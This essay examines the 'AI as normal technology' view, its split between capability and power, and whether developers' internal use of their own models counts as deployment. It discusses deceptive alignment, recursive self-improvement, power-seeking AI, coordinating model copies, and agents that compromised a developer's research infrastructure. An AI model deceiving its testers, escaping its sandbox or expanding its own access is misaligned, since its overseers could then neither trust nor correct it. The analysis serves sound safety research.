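# Capability and Power in "AI as Normal Technology": Does Access Inside an AI Developer Count as Granted Power?

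## The normal technology view and AI systems used by their own developers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the view of AI as normal technology in an essay of that name, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there in May 2026, according to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, over decades, and think people can keep control of it with methods that other industries already use.

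"AI as Normal Technology" argues, in part, that the danger of an AI system depends on the power people give it, and that capability alone does not confer that power. The title of a 2026 Ezra Klein Show interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, expresses the same idea. The claim is harder to apply to the companies that build AI, which now use their own models for their own coding and research, in some cases before anyone outside can use them.

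Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor or dull, though it is easily misread that way. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to offer an alternative to the habit of treating AI as an exception to everything known about technology, more like a new species than a new machine.

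Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe today's AI as a tool, to predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and to prescribe that people treat it as a tool and stay in control of it. The essay presents this as possible without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. The prescription could hold even if the prediction failed. If a company gave an AI system unrestricted control of its data centres, that would count against the prediction that organisations hold back from such things, but the prescription would still give grounds for criticising the company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something like this in the guide, where they call the view as much a prescription as a prediction and allow that human choices could bring about very different futures.

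### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction of slow effects on four stages, adapted from older work on how innovations spread. They define invention as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it). Innovation is making products from those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and lawmakers to change the rules. Since benefits and harms arise mostly in the later stages, a sudden jump in methods need not bring a sudden jump in effects.

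Electricity is their main example. Factories used to run on one steam engine, which drove machines all over the building through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left the rest of the factory alone, and they gained little. The gains came once they understood that electric power could be delivered wherever a machine stood, and so they could lay out the factory around the production line. That required new buildings and new ways of hiring and training workers. Paul A. David, whose history of electrification Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, found that the electric dynamo had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

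On the normal technology view, AI should be as slow partly because people are cautious where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues once listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most used statistical techniques that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients shows why caution is needed. It looked accurate in testing, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and in real hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. In other areas, people are slow to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Some learning also has to happen in the real world. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself,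 while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe.

The usage figures are out of date, but the argument does not depend on them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) agreed that programmers had adopted AI especially fast. He still maintained that the slowest stage, the reorganisation of work, had not really started even in software. This is hard to test for now, because 2026 is too early to tell whether a stage that takes decades has failed to arrive.

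Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about slow economic effects and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader can accept one and doubt the other. On safety, they hold that people can control AI without first solving alignment, that is, without making sure that the system itself pursues the right things, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI systems used by their own developers test this safety claim, because slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not protect against an accident at a developer.

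### The view it opposes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against what they call the superintelligence view, which holds that AI may soon outdo humans at nearly everything and escape their control. A prominent statement of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology".

Roughly, the argument is that AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which build better ones still, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Capability then rises faster than institutions can respond. The resulting system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. This can happen without bad faith or a malfunction, since the system may do exactly what its design or instructions specified when the specification was wrong. The standard example is an AI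 with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which takes over the world's resources to make them. In a subtler version, called deceptive alignment, the system behaves well during testing and becomes harmful only once it has enough power. If it is far more capable than its testers, it may be able to defeat every check they have.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that this will lead to catastrophic power. They argue that a system must prove reliable in less consequential decisions before an organisation trusts it with more consequential ones. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked it to fetch them quickly would fail early, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They treat deception as an engineering problem in which testers have advantages, including the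 ability to examine the system's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

The essay discusses recursive self-improvement only briefly, and the guide explains why. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the technical design of the system. Narayanan's favourite example is the clinical trial, which can take 10 to 15 years however clever the drug's designer is. Still, a footnote to the guide concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a break of this kind occurs. The concession matters here because the break would happen inside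 an AI developer.

Opponents of the normal technology view have not softened their position. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported in late November that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that yields AI more competent than any human expert, above 50%. Ege Erdil, who argued the more sceptical side in the same conversation, puts it at around 20%, and the two agreed that either number is high enough to require a serious plan. Within the industry, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

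In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call the opposing view "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will transform society by overcoming every obstacle. Few people who hold this view would call it that. The fear of losing control also does not depend on AI overcoming every obstacle, since a system that could never speed up a clinical trial might still do great damage if it had the right access.

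Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to what they regard as the median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. Even if their forecast is correct, catastrophe could remain a real possibility among the outcomes worse than the median, so the forecast is less reassuring than a quick reading suggests. They exclude military AI, saying that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That exception does not cover ordinary research and engineering at a commercial AI company, so their argument ought to apply there.

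### Agents, credentials and sandboxes

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools by an ordinary computer program, so that it can carry out a sequence of actions. When the model's output contains a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, the program executes it and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces the next command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. Because the model still only produces text, what it can change depends on which commands the program will execute, and on which machines.

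Access to those machines usually requires a credential, which is a password, key or token (a string of characters that software presents in place of a password) that lets its holder act on a computer system under a given identity. The machine checks the credential but often cannot detect whether an engineer or an agent presented it. So an agent that runs under an engineer's login can generally open whatever the engineer can, including things unrelated to the task.

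A sandbox restricts a program by running it in an isolated computing environment, often with its own files and little or no network connection, so that any damage it does stays inside. Developers train and test agents in sandboxes for this reason, but the isolation is only as good as the software that enforces it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on July 20, 2026, the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training (containers are a common form of sandbox) after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

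AI companies came to use agents in their own work within a few years. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote code on laptops until 2023, like people at any other technology firm. Then they began asking early chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their text editors. From 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. Now the agents also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

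Staff at an AI developer can use a new model before it launches. A chart of code output in Anthropic's account marks Claude Mythos Preview at two points, first for internal access and later for release, so the model was a working tool inside the company before it was a product. Staff can use such a model for both halves of AI development, engineering (writing code, setting up computing infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and working out what their results imply). At OpenAI, researchers often run several agents at once, though people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

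In a fairly typical incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, little more than some text about the problem and access to the cluster, the large group of linked computers running the jobs. Claude worked through the jobs and tested one setting at a time until it had isolated the cause, an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

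Claude could find the flag only because an engineer had given it access to the machines on which Anthropic trains its models. Nothing in the story is sinister, and an engineer with a failing cluster would be foolish to refuse the help.

It is unclear where an unreleased model doing such work belongs among the stages from invention to diffusion. No customer has bought it, and no hospital or law firm has reorganised its work around it, so by the standard of electricity's history its diffusion has barely begun. Yet the developer has already turned it into a tool, adopted the tool and begun to reorganise its own work around it. Several of the factors that Narayanan and Kapoor say slow diffusion also seem weaker inside the company. The developer need not share sensitive data with an outside supplier, its staff know the model better than anyone else does, and rules written for medical devices or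 cars do not govern how it debugs its own software.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks become real when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. A model used only inside the company that made it has reached no customer, but it may have considerable access to the company's code, machines and research. Is such a model powerful on their account?

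## How Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer by looking at what the model can change. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They added a definition of capability in *AGI is not a milestone*, a shorter piece from 2025 that they wrote just after OpenAI released its o3 model. Capability, there, is "the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. It has no agreed definition, but most versions describe a system that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks.)

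Narayanan and Kapoor call capability an intrinsic property of an AI system, whereas power depends on how people design the environment it operates in. When Anthropic's training jobs were crashing, Claude would have known just as much about software if it had been given only a chat window, but it could not have changed any settings on the cluster.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power because they think the word "intelligence" confuses the subject. Intelligence is hard to define across species, let alone measure on one scale, and they doubt that it explains human dominance. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and technology allow them to alter the planet's climate. Judged by power, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. This also implies that an AI could gain a great deal of power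 from better tools, without any change to the model itself.

### Amodei's "powerful AI", item by item

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the distinction with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei begins with things such a system could do well, which they classify as capabilities, and then describes things it could do in the world, which they classify as power.

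| Item in Amodei's description | Narayanan and Kapoor's label | What the system needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Proving unsolved theorems | Capability | A statement of the problem |
| Writing extremely good novels | Capability | A request |
| Writing difficult codebases from scratch | Capability | In practice, files to edit and a machine to run tests on |
| Taking actions on the internet | Power | A network connection and, often, accounts |
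| Taking directions from people | Power | A channel for instructions |
| Giving directions to people | Power | People who will follow them |
| Ordering materials | Power | An account and a budget |
| Directing experiments | Power | A laboratory or cluster, and authority over it |
| Watching videos | Power | Access to the videos |
| Making videos | Power | Software that produces them |

A few of these labels are odd. Watching a video modifies nothing, so it is not power by their definition, although someone has to provide the access. Making a video looks much like writing a novel. Writing a codebase can be either capability or power, because an agent that saves its code to a company's shared repository both solves a task and changes the company's software.

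"Directing experiments," the item that matters most for an AI developer, can mean either the skill of choosing a good experiment or the authority to have it run. A system could have either without the other. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this without changing much of their argument. They need only say that almost any activity raises two questions, whether the system could do it well and whether its environment lets it, and that people tend to confuse the two.

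### From capability to loss of control

A diagram in "AI as Normal Technology" presents the fear about advanced AI as a chain in which rising capability leads to rising power, and rising power leads to loss of control. Both camps expect capability to keep rising, so preventing loss of control requires breaking one of the two links.

People who hold the superintelligence view expect a sufficiently capable system to gain power one way or another, so they work on alignment, hoping that even an arbitrarily powerful system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe their view as the opposite, want to stop capability from turning into catastrophic power, and they expect much less from alignment.

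Their main argument against relying on alignment concerns misuse. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write a persuasive email to a company's employee. The model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud here, because the harmful plan exists only in the fraudster's own code. Judging the user's intentions would require a lot of information about the user, perhaps including personal data. Giving the model this extra access to improve its judgment would violate least privilege, the security principle that each actor gets only the access its task requires, and would create new ways for data to leak.

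This is a good argument about strangers who misuse a model. It is weaker when applied to misalignment in an agent that works for its own developer, because the developer knows who is giving the instructions and has often already shared the relevant code. Narayanan and Kapoor do credit alignment with reducing harmful outputs and making language models fit to sell.

A developer can work on both links in the diagram. Suppose limits on an AI's power fail one time in ten, and alignment does too. If the failures are independent, both occur only one time in a hundred. They may well not be independent, since a misaligned system could have a reason to look for gaps in its limits, but a developer would still be foolish to neglect either.

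### The argument in four premises

Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they do not number their premises. Their argument about capability and power needs four:

1. Harm depends on power, not on capability as such.
2. Capability belongs to the system, while power depends on its environment.
3. People design that environment.
4. People have the means and the incentive to keep an AI's power below the level at which it could cause a catastrophe.

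If all four are true, capability can keep growing and people can still avoid a catastrophe.

Premise 1 is based on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that power, not intelligence, is what is at stake in AI's effects. Their view that risks arise "primarily" from deployment also supports it, though "primarily" leaves room for exceptions. They add that context determines whether a capability is harmful. For example, the same paragraph in an email can advertise shoes or help someone steal from a bank account.

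Premise 2 comes almost word for word from *AGI is not a milestone*. It is close to a definition, so no experiment could refute it outright, though it could still be a bad way to divide things up.

On premise 3, Narayanan and Kapoor write in the same piece that humans have agency over the design of the environment and can choose to keep AI a tool regardless of its capability. They give medical research as an extreme case. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this, in which case no level of capability would enable an AI to do the whole job. Regulators and ethics committees are among those who make that decision, whereas the decision to give an agent access to a training cluster may fall to one engineer with a deadline.

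The argument depends mostly on premise 4, a claim about how organisations behave. Narayanan and Kapoor support it with a long list of control methods, from audits to access controls, and argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They add that regulation should fill the gaps. They also offer the example of the paperclip-stealing robot, which would fail early.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede one important exception. Even if bad safety practices would eventually put a company out of business, a very large company "might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They recommend preventing such concentrations of power, but this recommendation doesn't show that none exist now.

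Premise 3 does not establish the conclusion on its own, because people who can choose an AI's environment may not choose a safe one, just as some people who can save for retirement do not. Only premise 4 gives a reason to expect good choices.

### General and specific abilities

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability. Capability, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, is like her general ability, and power is like her specific one.

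The political philosopher Peter Morriss made a related distinction between "ability" and "ableness" in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. According to a short summary on the dictionary site Ozdic, an ability is a capacity that someone may use under particular conditions, and an ableness is that ability when the conditions hold. The political scientist Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, calls this distinction important for measuring what people can do.

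Ableness includes ability. The player at the service line needs her training as well as her racquet, and if the comparison is right, power is what results when capability meets an opportunity. It can be written as a function of both:

P = f(C, E)

In the same environment, a more capable AI system will usually have at least as much power as a less capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since they write that the environment determines how capabilities are "translated into power".

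So if C keeps rising, people can hold P steady only by tightening E. Suppose a developer runs an agent under an engineer's login and replaces the model inside it with a stronger one. The permissions stay the same, but the agent can do more with them, so its power has grown although nobody has granted it anything. Premise 2 survives because power still depends on the environment. But power also depends on capability, so a permission that was safe for last year's model may need to be reviewed.

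Opportunity matters even without skill. Kittle (2022) points out in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that a citizen is "able" to apply for a British passport even if she could never fill in the forms correctly. An organisation can likewise give an agent a permission that the agent lacks the skill to use well, and the agent can still cause accidents with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "simple" sense of ability in which anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, though they had no control over the result. In this sense, an agent with permission to delete files is able to delete the wrong ones. Accidents require access but very little capability, and they are the best evidence for premise 1.

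Calling capability "intrinsic" is more problematic. Kittle imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. Each has the general ability even when nothing is playing, but their abilities differ in the circumstances under which each would succeed. So even a general ability is partly defined by circumstances, whether or not those circumstances hold.

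Narayanan and Kapoor's own chess example raises the same problem. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they expect that a more competent successor to o3 would be superhuman at chess because it would download and run a chess engine, although language models by themselves were mediocre at best. Its superhuman chess would then depend on an internet connection and permission to run programs. Without these, the same model could no longer play at that level. So capability also seems to depend partly on environment.

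Narayanan and Kapoor could reply by stating capabilities relative to a fixed set of tools. Wherever the imagined model runs, it *would* beat anyone at chess if it had a connection and could run programs. Similarly, Marvin keeps his ability when the music stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between "narrow" abilities, which two people with the same internal constitution share, and "wide" abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Two copies of one model, one in a chat window and the other on a training cluster, fit the idea of internal duplicates unusually well.

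The reply successfully defends premise 2, but a capability score then means little without a list of the tools the model had during testing. If a developer tests a model with few tools and then uses it with many, the test has not measured the capability the developer is using.

Morriss calls it the "vehicle fallacy" to reduce power to the resources someone holds. By that argument, counting an agent's credentials would not measure its power. Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if resources are measured relative to what others have, since the power of money depends on its distribution. The same seems right for credentials. A key to the cluster gives an agent more power if nobody else can see or reverse what the agent does there.

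### Changing the environment and prevailing over people

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether power is over outcomes or over other people. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) traces the idea of power over outcomes to Thomas Hobbes and also finds it in Morriss, who treats power as the capacity to effect outcomes. The standard modern version of power over people comes from Robert Dahl, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Max Weber's older definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* quotes, involves carrying out one's own will "despite resistance".

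Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of power belongs with those of Hobbes and Morriss, since modifying the environment is a kind of outcome. Loss of control, however, concerns other people, because it happens when they try to stop or correct a system and cannot.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear reactor control as one of the few tasks that require superhuman speed. Engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts, and people keep control of the reactor as a whole. Such a tool is capable of large effects on its surroundings but has no power over the operators, who can overrule it. An AI agent that could have the same physical effects would be far more dangerous if nobody could overrule it.

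Abizadeh combines both ideas by defining an agent's social power as its capacity, within a given social structure, to effect outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. In a software company, engineers assist an AI agent when they give it a login or accept its code, and reviewers and security staff can resist it. Even a mediocre model can do a lot with a login that gives it broad access if nobody resists, but it would need to be much more capable to do something opposed by several people who check its work. The control methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are largely ways of organising that resistance in advance.

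An AI that could talk people into acting against their own interests might gain power over them through a chat window, without any credentials. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this. They criticise experiments in which subjects lost nothing by being persuaded, or only a small sum such as a £20 bonus that they gave up to charity. The criticism is fair, because people give to charity anyway. But tests this weak cannot show whether AI is dangerously persuasive, so the prediction remains mostly untested.

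It may also address the wrong problem. Engineers usually give an agent wider access because it helps with their own work, so nobody has to persuade them to act against their own interests.

It is also unclear what kind of thing has the power. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) distinguishes the causal powers of things from the power of intentional agents, which at its core is the capacity to obtain what one might want. A flood has only causal power. Abizadeh's mafia godfather has so much agential power that his henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. People who fear an AI takeover imagine something like the godfather, a system that has objectives and achieves them.

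Narayanan and Kapoor's definition also applies to the flood. This breadth lets them avoid the question of whether an AI really wants anything, because an agent that wipes a company's servers has modified its environment whether or not it wants anything. But the definition does not distinguish a system that does damage once from one that resists repair.

### Tasks that confer power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, focused on AI systems that resist human control. He set out a six-premise argument that misaligned AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

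Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who separate capability from power, Carlsmith defines advanced capabilities partly in terms of power. He says an AI has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation.

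The best reply is that other people and institutions grant the power. A scientist's discoveries bring influence because journals publish them, funders pay for more and universities offer jobs. An AI that made the same discoveries, but had no laboratory, money or legal standing, would produce results for other people to use, and those people would gain much of the power. Carlsmith concedes part of this when he calls his standard imprecise and accepts that the power a task yields can shift dramatically as society and technology change. That is roughly what one would expect from premise 2.

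The reply works much less well for hacking than for writing novels or proving theorems, where capability is easier to separate from power. Successful hacking often consists in getting access that nobody gave, so a system that does the task correctly also expands its own access. People decide whether to give the system the initial connection it needs, but it can then use that limited access to get much more. The same problem arises with persuasion when the system is asking for access.

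Carlsmith is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on the role of human decisions than his definition suggests. He uses the definition only to pick out systems whose pursuit of power would be worth taking seriously. The rest of his argument requires that people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and that some of the *deployed* systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (premise 4). People's choices therefore matter on his account too, but he expects worse choices than Narayanan and Kapoor do and is less confident that people could undo their mistakes. They disagree mainly about premise 4.

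Carlsmith also makes a point that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He writes that AI systems that do not seek power may still cause a lot of harm, but that this harm is easier to limit because they act only with the power they already have. How reassuring this is depends on how much power that is. It is very reassuring for a tool that drafts emails, but less so for an agent with wide access to the systems on which a company trains its models.

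### Power without a brilliant mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) separates the two concepts much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. In his May essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he says he once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which amounted to defining it as power. Someone pointed out that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

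If intelligence means something more like skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists, for example, do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, but doubts that training systems to be very good at tasks like coding does much to produce a political genius.

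His well-chosen examples show that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor need only this much, that intelligence is not sufficient for power. The examples don't show that intelligence matters little, as he may want to conclude, because ambition and luck matter too.

Patel then argues that intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain could build a global empire because it had many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. This should worry Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people and organisations to stay in control, because in Patel's future organisations may do very well while the people in them contribute less and less to that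 success.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a firm's power is granted too. A company can own property, borrow money and sign contracts only because courts and banks recognise it, and people could refuse to recognise one that no human runs. They also expect the dangers of handing over too much control to deter people from doing so. This is a good reply to the claim that automated firms are inevitable, but it is weaker against gradual change, in which each firm automates a little more because its competitors have, and nobody decides to let a firm run itself.

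A reader who answered Patel thought he had underestimated AI for a different reason. One system could run as thousands of nearly identical copies, and these might pursue a shared goal in ways that people could not prevent and perhaps could not detect. Patel's point about groups makes this hard to dismiss, because copies of a model could form a group without the usual difficulty of getting people to cooperate. Somebody would still have to supply the computers, but an AI developer already has them.

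## Whether use inside the developer counts as deployment

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when AI is "deployed, not when it is developed". A model used only by its developer might then seem to pose no risk yet, however many computers it runs on. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they wrote more cautiously that benefits and risks come "primarily" from deployment.

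The guide appeared five months after the essay, but its stronger wording probably doesn't reflect a change of mind, because the guide is presented as a simplified version of the essay's thesis. The word "deployed" is harder to interpret, because the essay defines invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, but not deployment.

"Deployment" can mean narrowly a company's release of a model to customers, or more widely any use, by the developer or anyone else, that lets the model's outputs affect something.

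Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to fix bugs in the software that trains its other models. On the narrow reading of "deployment", the model is still in development, so nothing it does there can be one of the risks Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, even if it deletes six months of data. On the wide reading, the developer deployed the model when it set it to work on the code, and the risk began then.

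The guide's sentence is informative but false on the narrow reading, since losing six months of data is plainly a harm. The wide reading makes it much closer to true, but then it means little more than that AI has no effects until someone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor may not mind, since they note in the guide that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and they call it a very weak claim themselves.

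### What Narayanan and Kapoor seem to mean

Their everyday use of the word fits the narrow reading better. In the guide, they describe companies deploying new capabilities to products that hundreds of millions of people use. They also mention model developers who work with "deployers", in this sense usually other companies, to ease the early difficulties of adoption. For example, OpenAI's engineers help the tractor maker John Deere give farmers advice on pesticides.

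Other passages fit the wide reading better. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about arms races to develop AI methods than about arms races to deploy AI applications, and a tool that repairs training code is an application whoever uses it. They also discuss an agent that escapes from a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" and copies itself, a danger that doesn't depend on how many customers the deployer has. And they warn against "AI organizations", complex systems of many agents that stay under the developer's control and work alongside ordinary organisations instead of joining them. They think such designs could produce superintelligence "in the sense of power" by giving AI more autonomy and more access to resources, which a developer can do without releasing the system.

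The clearest evidence is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk in November 2025 with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also oppose giving current AIs autonomous control over critical systems, and their extreme examples include data centres and tech companies as well as nuclear weapons.

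An AI developer is a tech company that trains its models in data centres. A rule against AI control of data centres would be very strange if it applied only after a product launch, because a misaligned system in charge of a data centre is just as dangerous before its release. This is true even if Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of customers, such as an online retailer that hands its business over to a chatbot.

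Both sides also want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems while developers are still training them. They agree that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous, and possibly catastrophic, if they happened in secret. This second agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reason they give is that secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor could still hold that the harm itself would come later, when someone used the system.

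Finally, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) devotes more than 13,000 words to incidents that include several during tests at OpenAI. Kapoor and Narayanan would hardly have called the test incidents a loss of control if they thought a model could do no harm before its release.

The wide reading is therefore fairer. Narayanan and Kapoor were probably thinking about AI's effects on society when they wrote the sentence, and didn't consider use inside the developer.

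### Which arguments depend on slow spread

Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". They are answering people who cite ChatGPT's rapid growth as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. A release gives people access, but diffusion also depends on how many of them use the product, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Similarly, most American doctors in one survey said they used AI, but the survey counted software that types up dictated notes.

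These are good reasons to expect slow economic effects, which depend on many people changing how they work. An accident may need only one team with one badly configured agent, so a gap between deployment and diffusion is reassuring about mass unemployment but not about accidents. If anything, the gap is a little worrying, because the guide also concedes that companies can now deploy new capabilities instantly.

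Kapoor and Narayanan drew a similar line in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. They reply that only their labour argument relies on slow diffusion. Their argument about misuse relies on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that an attacker does not need to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

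Neither does an agent inside an AI company. No hospital has to reorganise before the agent can delete a file.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse may not be able to replace their argument from slow diffusion here. Their main evidence is that programs for finding software flaws have far outperformed unaided experts for years, and that anyone can download them. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, but defenders used the same tools and had deeper access to the systems they were protecting. This advantage shrinks inside an AI developer, because the agent may have much the same access as the defenders. Their proposals, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids or better screening of synthetic biology orders, would help against an agent that escaped the developer's systems, but would do little for a company whose own agent had corrupted its training code.

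The essay is mostly a case against what Kapoor and Narayanan call extraordinary intervention. They list three features that make a government measure more extraordinary and therefore harder to justify:

- It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers.

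Restricting the release of a model can burden a company for what criminals might do with its product and cut the public off from something useful. Kapoor and Narayanan add that it would not work for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for governments to guard. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking.

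Little of this applies to a rule about how a developer uses its own unreleased models. If the company's agent causes the damage, the company is directly responsible, and the public loses no product it already had. A legislature could pass the rule in the ordinary way. So Narayanan and Kapoor can oppose licences for releasing models and still support limits on internal use, which they would have less reason to object to by their own criteria.

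### What the wide reading costs

If use inside the developer counts as deployment, the safety argument in "AI as Normal Technology" still holds. None of its four premises refers to customers or a release, so people could in principle keep an AI's power low inside the developer as well as outside. But slow diffusion can't help them do so inside the developer.

This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the guide's sentence that people need not "fret as much" about how fast capabilities develop. Since risks arise at deployment, they say, people have many points at which to intervene. That is reasonable if a model has to pass through product teams, customers and regulators before it can do much harm. But inside the developer, an engineer might put a new model to work on the day its training ends. Then only the company's own staff could intervene, and they are also the people who want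 to use the model.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes another constraint on the speed of AI adoption that is also weaker inside a developer. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises it as the idea that other products, like self-driving cars, need slow practice in the real world, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs. Inside the developer, the people who try out a coding agent are engineers whose job is to make it work. The agent can fail hundreds of times a day on the company's own software, where automatic tests catch many of the errors within minutes.

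Narayanan and Kapoor's safety case mostly does not depend on slow diffusion. But they do argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives regulators time to step in. Readers who find this reassuring about AI in hospitals should not extend it to AI developers, where premise 4 has to hold without that extra time. It also has to hold again each time a more capable model inherits the previous model's permissions.

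### Stix and Pistillo on internal deployment

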